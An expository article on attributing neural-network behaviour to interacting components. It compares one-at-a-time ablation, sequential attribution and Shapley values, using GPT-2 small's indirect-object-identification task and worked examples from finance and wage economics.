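# Shapley values versus one-at-a-time ablation for attributing model behaviour to interacting components

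## What does an ablation measure, and what is being divided up?

Attribution means assigning credit for a neural network's behaviour to the parts that produce it. A researcher picks something the network does, such as completing a sentence correctly, and gives each part a number for its share. The evidence usually comes from ablation, in which the researcher switches a part off, runs the network again and records how the behaviour changes. The parts may be components inside the network or features of its input, such as the words of a prompt.

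Three procedures turn such measurements into scores. One-at-a-time attribution scores every part separately. Sequential attribution adds or removes the parts in a fixed order and scores each by the change at its step. The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, averages a part's effect over all possible orders. The three procedures agree if the parts act independently, but they can disagree badly if the parts interact.

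### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position, and each layer adds its output to that vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They say a layer "reads" from the stream by applying a linear map to it and "writes" to it by adding its output.

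In each layer, several attention heads first run in parallel, each moving information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. Then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. Each of its neurons adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron is active. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these into probabilities.

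A component is any part of the model that an experimenter can switch off separately, such as a head, a neuron, a whole MLP layer, or an edge (the connection that carries one part's output into another's input). The experimenter chooses how finely to divide the model. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so counting each head and each MLP layer as a component gives 156. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the same model.

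Researchers often test their methods on one small behaviour of this model, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as probable as the other. The model ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time. The correct name's probability averaged 49%, since the model also assigns probability to words that are neither name.

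These figures depend on the prompts and the scoring rule. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from a logit difference of 2.57 in the same model, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. So two IOI studies may be dividing up different totals.

### Switching a component off

To ablate a component, the experimenter runs the model up to that component, replaces its output with a stand-in value, and recomputes everything downstream. The downstream components keep their weights but receive altered inputs.

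The difficulty in ablating a component is choosing what to replace its output with, because a transformer has "no null value for a component's output" (Oskin, 2026, *Through the Looking Glass*). Zero is the obvious choice, and many studies use it. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value for the rest of the network. Later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, and zeroing the head removes that offset along with the information. They also found that zeroing gave noisy results.

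Wang and colleagues used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes only the information that varies across those prompts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs to solve the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names.

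Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another input, drawn at random. Counterfactual ablation chooses the other input more carefully, using the same prompt with different names. Li and Janson added optimal ablation, which measures how well the model could have done on the task without the component. They replace the component's output with the constant that harms performance least on average, which they find by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

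Their case for it rests on a distinction between two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement value does by inserting false or incoherent information. Suppose a classifier sees one of two equally common inputs with different labels, and depends wholly on one component to tell them apart. If the experimenter ablates the component by only deleting its information, a sensible output is 50–50, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If the experimenter ablates it by pasting in its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label with complete confidence, and the loss is infinite.

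Li and Janson measured how much this matters for the 156 components of GPT-2 small on IOI. Their loss gap is how far the ablated model's predicted probabilities are from the intact model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Ablation | Stand-in for the component's output | Mean loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
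|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | Its output on a random other prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | Its average output | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | Its output on the prompt with other names | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | The least damaging constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation cannot measure more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation, because it uses the constant that does the least damage. The expected damage from a random replacement that ignores the input is a weighted average of the damage from constants, so it cannot be below that minimum. The size of the difference is not guaranteed, though, and it turns out to be large. For the median component, almost nine tenths of the damage measured by zero ablation comes from the replacement value rather than the missing information. The ranking of components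 also changes, as the correlation of 0.590 shows.

Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation could make a component look less important than it is, because a well-chosen constant might activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms waste capacity. That is a guess about how networks use capacity, and Wang and colleagues had already reported backup heads for the IOI task.

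These results are from 2024, and later work using the method has not settled the question. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes optimal ablation as an option. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) applied optimal ablation to circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections meant to reproduce its behaviour on a task. Agreement with the full model improved for some circuits on a code-documentation task, but large gaps remained on IOI. Poor replacement values are evidently not the only reason a circuit behaves differently from the full model.

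The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't always matter much. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), a study of factual recall in GPT-2 small, the same group of components ranks first under both methods, though the size of the effects differs. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) finds that replacing weights in Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, with their overall mean has nearly the same effect as zeroing them, because the mean is tiny compared with the weights it replaces.

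Oskin's measurements suggest that the choice between zero, mean and resample ablation matters most when most of the model is ablated. He identified the components that carried a given prediction in a model built like GPT-2 small. Ablating only those components changed the prediction in 81%, 74% and 75% of cases under zero, mean and resample ablation respectively. The three methods roughly agree here on whether the prediction changes, though Li and Janson's finer measure still separates them. When he instead kept those components and ablated everything else, the prediction survived in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases. Most of what the model writes at a position pushes against the predicted token, so zeroing the rest of the network also removes that opposition and makes the remaining components look more effective than they are. An attribution method that relies on heavily ablated models is therefore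 sensitive to the choice of ablation.

What "absent" means for a component of a trained network depends on the form of ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further and places all forms of ablation on one graded scale.

### Ablating a trained model or training another one

Machine-learning papers also use "ablation" for a different experiment. In a typical "ablation study", researchers retrain their system without one part and compare the results, as *IBCircuit* (2026) does with the terms of its training objective. Retraining shows what a model could manage without that part, whereas ablating a trained model shows what that model uses.

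Suppose two input features carry identical information and a trained model relies on only one of them. Ablating that feature and retraining without it give different results, both correct. Ablation ruins the predictions, but a retrained model learns to use the other feature and predicts just as well.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) brings 26 explanation methods under one framework, and both approaches appear among them. Some of those methods train a separate model for every subset of features, while others perturb a single model. Li and Janson make the same distinction and consider a compromise, which is to train the network with dropout. Dropout zeroes random components during training, so the network learns to treat zero as a sign of absence, and zero ablation then gives a cleaner measurement. But this training changes the network and encourages it to spread the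 same work over many components, which makes it harder to separate their contributions. Anyone who wants to explain an existing model has to ablate that model as it stands.

### The value function

Covert and colleagues describe every removal method by three choices: how to remove a part, which behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results. The first two choices define what game theorists call a value function, v. For any subset S of the set N of components under study, v(S) is the behaviour measured after ablating every component in N that is not in S. One-at-a-time scores, sequential scores and Shapley values are different summaries of the same v.

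Whether a component counts as helpful or harmful can depend on which behaviour is measured. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name. Cutting off their direct route to the output raises the logit difference, so the heads are harmful by that measure. Li and Janson use a loss gap in which any departure from the intact model's predictions counts as damage. The same heads would then count as useful, because they help to make the model behave as it does.

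*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) sets out the same structure for an investment process whose features, such as a leverage limit or a return forecast, an analyst can turn on or off. The baseline, v(∅), is the value with everything off. The marginal contribution of a component i to a set S that lacks it is the change from adding it, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Each component has one marginal contribution for every set it can be added to, which makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ when there are n components. For each of the 156 components of GPT-2 small, that is a 47-digit number.

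An ordinary ablation measures only one of these, the leave-one-out score v(N) − v(N without i), by comparing the intact model with the model that lacks i. The opposite extreme is the add-one-in score v({i}) − v(∅), which the experimenter measures by ablating everything and then restoring i alone.

An attribution divides up the total effect, v(N) − v(∅). Moehle and colleagues require "full attribution", meaning that the scores plus the baseline, v(∅), must add up to the performance with every component on. The baseline itself is not divided because it cannot be credited to any component under study. Part of the network is usually still working at the baseline. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads, so in a value function built on their set-up, the MLP layers would still be running at v(∅) and the mean-ablated heads would still supply grammatical information. Choosing a different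 N or a different replacement for the ablated outputs changes the baseline, and therefore the amount to be divided.

In optimal ablation, the best constant for one head depends on which other components are ablated, and Li and Janson say that refitting the constants for every candidate circuit is intractable. *MIB* instead fits a constant for each component in advance and reuses it throughout. This makes v well defined, but the constants may not be optimal when several components are ablated together.

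### When nothing interacts

Attribution is trivial when components don't interact. Suppose a model has two components, A and B, and a baseline logit difference of 0.5. A adds 2 to the difference and B adds 1, regardless of what the other does.

| Intact components | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| A | 2.5 |
| B | 1.5 |
| A and B | 3.5 |

Restoring A raises v by 2 whether B is ablated (from 0.5 to 2.5) or intact (from 1.5 to 3.5). Restoring B likewise raises v by 1 whether or not A is intact. The two scores sum to the total effect, 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. In general, v is additive if v(S) equals the baseline plus a fixed amount for each component in S. Each component's marginal contribution is then the same for every set, so one ablation per component is enough to find them all.

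Real transformers would behave this way if the output were a linear function of the residual stream, which is itself a sum, and no component read what another had written. But later components do read what earlier ones wrote, so after an ablation, as Oskin points out, the remaining components compute something else. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, add that normalisation, the rescaling of the stream before each layer, also makes the components depend on one another. Wang and colleagues found an early example of this interaction in GPT-2 small. The model still did well on IOI when they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first.

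## Why do one-at-a-time scores fail to add up, and why do sequential scores depend on order?

One-at-a-time scores can sum to less than the total effect. For example, the later MLP layers of GPT-2 small each matter little to IOI but matter a great deal together. The scores can also sum to more than the total. Sequential scores always sum to the total, but a component's score depends on its place in the order. Both failures have the same cause, which we can see in a model with just two components.

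### The three formulas

Each procedure scores a component i by one of its marginal contributions. The procedures differ only in which other components are intact when i is added.

| Procedure | Score of component i | Intact components that i joins |
|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | v({i}) − v(∅) | None |
| Leave-one-out | v(N) − v(N without i) | All the others |
| Sequential | v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) | P, the components before i in the chosen order |

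The first component in an order always gets its add-one-in score, and the last gets its leave-one-out score. All three procedures need only about one measurement per component. Names vary between fields. Moehle and colleagues reserve "one-at-a-time" for the add-one-in score. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) calls the add-one-in score the "pure" effect and the leave-one-out score the "full" effect.

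A sequential attribution can start from the intact model or from one with every component ablated. Restoring A, then B, then C takes the model through the same states, in reverse, as ablating C, then B, then A, so the scores are the same. Ablating in the order A, B, C usually gives different scores.

Junike, Stier and Christiansen (2023), in *Sequential decompositions at their limit*, trace the sequential method, now also used on neural networks, to Oaxaca and Blinder, who used it in 1973 to break down wage gaps between groups. Banks still use it to explain why one forecast of credit losses differs from the last. An analyst replaces the old inputs with the new ones one at a time, reruns the forecast after each replacement, and attributes the resulting change to the input just replaced. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, call this "walk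 analysis" and warn that some of the half-updated runs may be impossible or meaningless, for example if a new model expects data in a format that the old file lacks.

An ablated network always runs, but its intermediate states raise a similar worry. Leave-one-out scores come from nearly intact models, while add-one-in scores come entirely from heavily ablated ones, where Oskin found that the choice of stand-in value matters most. Sequential attribution uses models at every level of ablation in between.

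### The OR case and the AND case

Suppose a model has two components, A and B, and v measures a behaviour that is either absent (0) or present (1). In the OR case, either component is enough, so v is 0 with both ablated and 1 otherwise. In the AND case, the behaviour needs both, so v is 1 with both intact and 0 otherwise. In each case, ablating both lowers v from 1 to 0, so the total effect is 1.

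| Procedure | OR: A | OR: B | OR: residual | AND: A | AND: B | AND: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sequential, A then B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sequential, B then A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR case, each component produces the entire behaviour when added alone, so the add-one-in scores sum to 2. The leave-one-out scores are both 0 because each component can replace the other. A researcher who ran only single ablations would conclude that neither component matters, although ablating both eliminates the behaviour.

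In the AND case, restoring one component alone does not produce the behaviour, so both add-one-in scores are 0. Ablating either component destroys the behaviour, so each leave-one-out score is 1, and their sum is again double the total.

The sequential scores sum to 1 in every row because each step starts from the value at which the previous step ended, so the intermediate values cancel and leave v(N) − v(∅). But one component gets all the credit, even though A and B play the same role in the model. In the OR case it is the first component added, and in the AND case it is the last.

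### Four conditions on an attribution

Moehle and colleagues set three conditions besides full attribution. Correct baseline requires the amount credited to the baseline to equal v(∅). Fairness means that relabelling the components only relabels the scores, so components with identical effects get identical scores. Monotonicity means that if v changes without lowering any of a component's marginal contributions, the component's score does not fall.

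| Procedure | Full attribution | Correct baseline | Fairness | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

In the two small cases, the one-at-a-time scores sum to 0 or 2 instead of 1, and the sequential scores differ between two interchangeable components. All three procedures use the measured v(∅), here 0, as the baseline.

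Testing monotonicity requires changing v. If v({A}) rises from 0 to 0.5 in the AND case, A contributes 0.5 on its own instead of 0, and it still contributes 1 when it joins B. Its add-one-in score rises and its leave-one-out score stays the same. Its sequential score rises if A comes first and stays the same if A comes second. For any v, none of these scores can fall when all of the component's marginal contributions rise or stay the same, because each score is one of those contributions.

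One-at-a-time scores cannot always be rescaled to sum to the total. In the OR case, the leave-one-out scores are both zero, and no multiple of zero is 1. Where rescaling is possible, it can violate monotonicity. Suppose v is 0 with both components ablated, 1 with only A present, 1 with only B present and 3 with both present. The rescaled add-one-in scores are 1.5 each. If B then contributes one unit more in every setting, the values become 0, 1, 2 and 4. A's marginal contributions are still 1 and 2, but its rescaled score drops to 1.33.

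Adding the residual to the baseline doesn't work either. In the OR case, add-one-in scores would require a baseline of −1, but the measured baseline is 0. Moehle and colleagues cite a proof that only the Shapley value, which averages the sequential scores over all orders, meets all four conditions.

The unfairness of sequential scores matters more when the order is arbitrary. One textbook method in finance scores the choice of countries before the choice of stocks because managers often decide in that order. Someone could similarly defend scoring a transformer's layers in the order they run. But the 12 heads within a layer of GPT-2 small run in parallel, so there is no running order to help choose among their roughly 479 million possible orders.

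Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, treat full attribution as the critical condition for explaining models and doubt that the usual axioms of game theory add much. They consider a sequential attribution acceptable if there is a good reason for its order. Such a reason is hard to find for parallel heads.

### Interaction terms

The OR and AND cases suggest that something in v belongs to A and B jointly, and that the procedures disagree about who should get it. Interaction terms make this exact. For two components, the term is

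d({A, B}) = v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅).

The interaction term is the joint effect of A and B minus their two separate effects. It equals 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the OR case and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the AND case. For a pair, a negative term means redundancy and a positive term means synergy.

The definition extends to sets of any size. Start with d(∅) = v(∅). For every larger set S, take v(S) and subtract the terms of all its smaller subsets, including the empty one. Il Idrissi and colleagues also give the explicit form,

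d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of components in S. For a single component, d({i}) is v({i}) − v(∅), its effect alone.

The terms are defined so that v(S) is the sum of d(T) over all subsets T of S. The total effect is therefore the sum of d(S) over all non-empty sets S, and v is additive exactly when d(S) is zero for every set of two or more components. Each attribution procedure is a rule for distributing these terms among the components.

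**Add-one-in.** With everything else ablated, restoring i brings in only d({i}). The scores leave out every joint term, so the residual is

Σ d(S), summed over all sets of two or more components.

**Leave-one-out.** Ablating i in the intact model removes every term whose set includes i, and i's score is the sum of them all. A term for three components therefore counts three times across the scores, and in general d(S) counts |S| times when it should count once. The residual is

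−Σ (|S| − 1) d(S), summed over the same sets.

In sequential scoring, a joint term d(S) appears in v only when all the members of S are intact, so the member restored last gets all of d(S). Each term counts exactly once, so the scores add up, but they depend on the order because a different order can change which member is restored last.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove the expressions for the two one-at-a-time scores and illustrate them with the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. If each feature equals 1 when intact and 0 when ablated, each of the five pieces is an interaction term with the value 1, and the total effect is 5.

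| Procedure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | −3 |
| Sequential, x₁ then x₂ then x₃ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Sequential, x₃ then x₂ then x₁ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The leave-one-out residual is −3 because the scores count the pair term twice and the triple term three times, instead of once each. In the sequential rows, x₁ scores 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes last, because in last place it is also credited with both joint terms.

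The two residuals are equal and opposite if components interact only in pairs. If they aren't, some interactions must involve three or more components. The sign of a term is harder to interpret for these larger sets. For example, if any one of three components is enough for a behaviour, each pair has a term of −1, but the triple has a term of +1 because the pair terms subtract the overlap too many times.

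Components can interact even when the residual is zero, because a redundant pair and a synergistic pair can cancel out. In an example from Moehle and colleagues, an investment portfolio returned 6.4% at the baseline, 5.2% with the manager's choice of countries, 9.4% with the choice of stocks and 8.3% with both. The add-one-in residual is only 0.1 percentage points, the sum of −0.1 for Japan, +0.2 for the United States and zero for Britain. Averaging over many prompts could similarly hide opposite interactions in a language model.

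Comparing orders avoids this problem, since all orders give the same scores only if v is additive. If v isn't additive, take a smallest set S of two or more components whose term d(S) isn't zero, and pick a member i. If i arrives first, its score is d({i}). If i arrives right after the other members of S and before everything else, its score is d({i}) + d(S), which differs from d({i}) because d(S) isn't zero.

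### How large are the failures in practice?

Finance offers unusually clean tests of this arithmetic because an analyst can compute v exactly for any combination of inputs. Moehle and colleagues simulated a stock portfolio with seven features that they could turn on or off. Five were signals for predicting returns, one made the strategy account for taxes, and one limited risk to 2%. They measured risk by how far the portfolio was likely to stray from its benchmark. Risk was 0.1% with every feature off and 2.0% with every feature on.

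The add-one-in scores and the baseline summed to a risk of 14.7%, leaving a residual of −12.7 points. Each signal alone pushed the portfolio far from the benchmark. The risk limit's score showed no reduction in risk, because there was none to reduce when the limit was added alone.

The leave-one-out scores and the baseline summed to −1.0%, leaving a residual of 3.0 points. Removing any one signal did not lower the risk, because the other four still raised it to the limit. The scores therefore attributed none of the risk to any signal, even though the signals had created it together.

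The residuals −12.7 and 3.0 are far from equal and opposite, so pairwise interactions alone cannot account for them. Interchangeable signals would produce a similar pattern. If any one of five components is enough for an effect of 1, the add-one-in scores sum to 5 and the leave-one-out scores to 0, so the residuals are −4 and 1. In the simulation, the ratio between the sizes of the two residuals was about 4 for risk and about 5 for both taxable gains and turnover. Returns did not follow this pattern, with residuals of −1.0 and 1.2.

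Interactions can reverse the sign of a score. Taking taxes into account increased trading when it was the only active feature, but reduced trading when the others were also active.

Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar reversal in a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" had a negative effect on its own and a positive one when the other words were present. It interacted positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable", which makes sense for a word that signals a contrast.

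Flaig and Junike (2023), in *Profit and loss attribution*, followed a US corporate bond through twenty business years, from 2003 to 2022, from the standpoint of a European investor. European insurers must explain such profits and losses to regulators, factor by factor. Three factors determine the bond's price in euros:

price = x / (1 + r + s)¹⁰,

where x is the value of a dollar in euros, r is the interest rate and s is the credit spread (the extra return that investors demand for the risk of default). A factor counts as "ablated" if it keeps its value from the start of the period and as "intact" if it takes its value from the end.

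Currency multiplies everything else in this formula, so it interacts with both of the other factors. Its score is the change in the exchange rate times the bond's dollar price, using the old price if the analyst updates currency first and the new price if last.

In 2020, the add-one-in scores left −2.4% of the bond's face value unexplained. In 2022, the currency score varied by 1.9 percentage points across the six orders. These are among the more striking of the twenty years. Over the whole period, the unexplained amount averaged 0.3% to 0.4% in absolute terms, and the currency score differed between orders by an average of 0.4 points when calculated monthly.

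Flaig and Junike obtained the figures for 2020 and 2022 by attributing each quarter separately and adding up the results. Although small changes have small interactions, shortening the steps reduced the average unexplained amount only slightly, from 0.4% with yearly steps to 0.3% with daily ones. Junike and colleagues explain that even with infinitely short steps, sequential scores can depend on the order if the factors' movements are correlated.

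A second example from Flaig and Junike shows a factor disappearing from the attribution altogether. A European investor buys the S&P 500, an index of US stocks, at 880 dollars and signs a contract to sell 880 dollars at the current exchange rate of 0.95 euros. The contract protects the original investment against a fall in the dollar, but it doesn't cover any later gain. With X as the exchange rate and Y as the index, the portfolio is worth

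XY + 880 (0.95 − X) euros.

During 2003 the index rose to 1,110 and the dollar fell to 0.79 euros. The portfolio's value went from 836.0 to 1,017.7 euros, a gain of 181.7. If only the exchange rate had changed, the value would have stayed at 836.0, because the contract would have offset the loss exactly. If only the index had changed, the value would have been 1,054.5.

| Procedure | Currency | Stock index | Residual |
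|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | 0 | 218.5 | −36.8 |
| Leave-one-out | −36.8 | 181.7 | 36.8 |
| Sequential, currency first | 0 | 181.7 | 0 |
| Sequential, index first | −36.8 | 218.5 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | −18.4 | 200.1 | 0 |

The interaction term is −36.8 euros, the 230-dollar gain multiplied by the 0.16-euro fall in the dollar. Currency matters only because the index rose, so its add-one-in score is zero. The sequential attribution with currency first also gives it zero, but leaves no residual from which the analyst could detect the interaction. A manager who relied on either score could wrongly conclude that the portfolio had no exposure to the dollar.

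Flaig and Junike report averages over the two orders of 20.45 for currency and 161.25 for the index, but their formula and inputs give −18.4 and 200.1. The error doesn't affect their argument, but it hides the fact that currency reduced the gain.

### Gains that multiply

The same problem arises when researchers retrain a model without one of its parts. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much various inventions had improved the training of language models. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one design choice at a time with an older alternative, and retrained it. They scored each choice by how many times as much computation the older version needed to reach the same performance. The largest score was 1.87×, for moving normalisation from after each layer's computation to before it.

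Multiplying the individual gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM (the type of network that dominated language modelling before transformers), but the measured figure was 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" transformer by reverting the activation function, normalisation, encoding of word positions and learning-rate schedule together. Based on the individual gains, the predicted difference was 3.55×, but the measured difference was 1.33×. The prediction is about 2.7 times too high in both comparisons, so almost all of the discrepancy comes from these four choices.

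Gains that multiply add on a logarithmic scale, so the residual has to be calculated on that scale. The individual gains sum to 4.44 doublings of efficiency, while the measured joint gain is 2.98 doublings, which leaves a residual of −1.46 doublings.

These are leave-one-out scores, because each comes from removing one choice from an otherwise modern model. Leave-one-out scores that exceed the total are typical of the AND case, in which parts depend on one another, rather than of redundancy, in which each part does some of the others' work. Gundlach and colleagues offer a similar explanation. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because it doesn't fit the rest of the machine. Swapping the engine alone would then exaggerate how much engines have improved.

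The size of the discrepancy is uncertain. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Gundlach and colleagues get 2.7× from individual training runs, much closer to the predicted 3.55×. They also retrained the model after every change, so their results don't measure interactions inside a fixed, trained network.

The logarithmic scale also affects what counts as an interaction. If two inventions give gains of 2× and 3× separately and 6× together, they do not interact on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, v takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the interaction term is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2.

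Researchers face the same choice when they ablate a language model. In the earlier example, two components add 2 and 1 to a baseline logit difference of 0.5 without interacting. If v is instead the probability of the correct name, counting only the two names, it is 0.622 at the baseline, 0.924 with the first component, 0.818 with the second and 0.971 with both. The interaction term is now −0.149, so the components look partly redundant. This happens because a probability already close to 1 has little room to rise.

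## What does averaging over all orders change?

The Shapley value averages each component's sequential score over all possible orders, so it does not depend on any one order. The scores sum to v(N) − v(∅) in every order, so their averages have the same sum. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in the early 1950s to divide what a group of players gains by cooperating. In an attribution, the components are the players.

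In the OR and AND cases, each component has a Shapley value of 1/2, because it adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other. Two components that each add 1/2 independently also have Shapley values of 1/2. Ablating A alone lowers v by 0 in the OR case, by 1 in the AND case and by 1/2 in the independent case. Interchangeable components get equal Shapley values, but those values don't show how the components interact or what a single ablation will do.

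### Three formulas for the same number

A model with three components can combine the OR and AND cases. Suppose A and B are attention heads that can each find the right name, and C is a later head that copies the name to the output. The behaviour is present (v = 1) if C and at least one of A and B are intact, and absent (v = 0) otherwise. Game theorists call this the glove game, in which A and B each own a right-hand glove, C owns the only left-hand glove, and only a pair has value.

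The definition of the Shapley value averages over the n! orders of n components:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all orders,

where P is the set of components that come before i. Three components have six orders.

| Order of restoring | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
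| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Many orders put the same set S before i, and i makes the same marginal contribution in all of them. There are |S|! ways to arrange the members of S and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the components after i. Christiansen (2023), in *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions*, uses this count to turn the average over orders into a weighted sum over sets:

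φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i.

With three components, the Shapley value weights the effect of adding A by 1/3 when no other component is present, 1/6 for each case where one other is present, and 1/3 when both are. A changes v only when C is the only other component present, so its Shapley value is 1/6.

Averaging over all orders gives every set size the same total weight, 1/n, so the add-one-in and leave-one-out scores each get a weight of 1/n in the Shapley value. For the 156 components of GPT-2 small, an ordinary single ablation gets less than 1% of the weight. Half of the weight goes to models with fewer than half of the other components intact, so the scores are sensitive to the choice of stand-in value.

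The remaining formula uses the interaction terms. Each d(S) goes to whichever member of S comes last, and over all orders each member comes last equally often, so each gets an equal share:

φᵢ = Σ d(S)/|S|, summed over all sets S that contain i.

In the example, d({A, C}) and d({B, C}) are 1, d({A, B, C}) is −1, and the other terms are zero. A gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and C gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

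The leave-one-out scores here are 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. They sum to the total, so a researcher who checked only the residual would find no discrepancy and might conclude that C alone produces the behaviour. The Shapley values at least show that A and B matter.

### Why these weights?

Averaging over all orders avoids problems that arise when a researcher scores a component by the average performance of all the sets that contain it, a method that looks just as natural. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) demonstrate these problems in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. In their example, components 1, 2 and 3 achieve 1, 2 and 4 alone. Components 1 and 2 achieve 3 together, 1 and 3 achieve 5, 2 and 3 achieve 7, and all three achieve 8. The average-performance scores are 4.25, 5 and 6, which sum to nearly double the 8 that the components achieve together. Component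 1 always adds exactly 1, but its score would rise to 5.75 if component 2 added 3 more to every set it joined. The Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5. Component 1 gets the 1 it adds, and components 2 and 3 split the one extra unit they produce together.

Four conditions, or axioms, single out the Shapley value.

| Axiom | Requirement | Consequence for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores sum to v(N) − v(∅) | Every joint effect must go to individual components |
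| Symmetry | Two components with the same marginal contribution to every set that lacks both get the same score | A component's layer and mechanism make no difference if the measurements agree |
| Null player | A component that never changes v scores 0 | A component must be useless in every ablated model, not just in the intact one |
| Additivity | If v is the sum of two value functions, its scores are the sums of theirs | Averaging the scores for single prompts gives the scores for average behaviour |

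Gevaert and Saeys also prove that only one rule satisfies all four. Their proof starts with a value function that equals c when every member of a set R is intact and 0 otherwise. Components outside R never change its value, so they score 0. The members of R are interchangeable and their scores must sum to c, so each gets c/|R|. Any v is its baseline plus a sum of such functions, one for each non-empty set R, with c equal to d(R). By additivity, each component's score is the sum of d(R)/|R| over the sets R that contain it, which is the equal-split formula. The four conditions of Moehle and colleagues lead to the same rule, using monotonicity instead of additivity.

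Because of additivity, a head's Shapley value for the logit difference in the IOI task is its value for the correct name's logit minus its value for the other name's. No such rule holds for probabilities, because they are not linear in the logits.

Symmetry is more troublesome. Suppose head B does nothing while head A works, but takes over if A is ablated. The measurements are the same as in the OR case, so B gets half the credit for the behaviour even though it contributes nothing in the intact model. No rule based on v alone can distinguish this backup from a head that works all the time.

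The axioms suit ablation well in one respect, because a component is either intact or ablated. Christiansen points out that they have less force for functions of continuous inputs. The usual practice there, computing a separate Shapley value at each input, ignores the rest of the function. He needs nine axioms, including continuity, to justify the average for such functions.

### The average in economics

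Economists arrived at the same average because they were unhappy with sequential methods. Studies in the 1990s had used them to divide changes in wages among causes such as the minimum wage and union membership. Biewen (2013), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, traces the proposal to average over all sequences to two working papers from 1999, one by Anthony Shorrocks and the other by Chantreuil and Trannoy.

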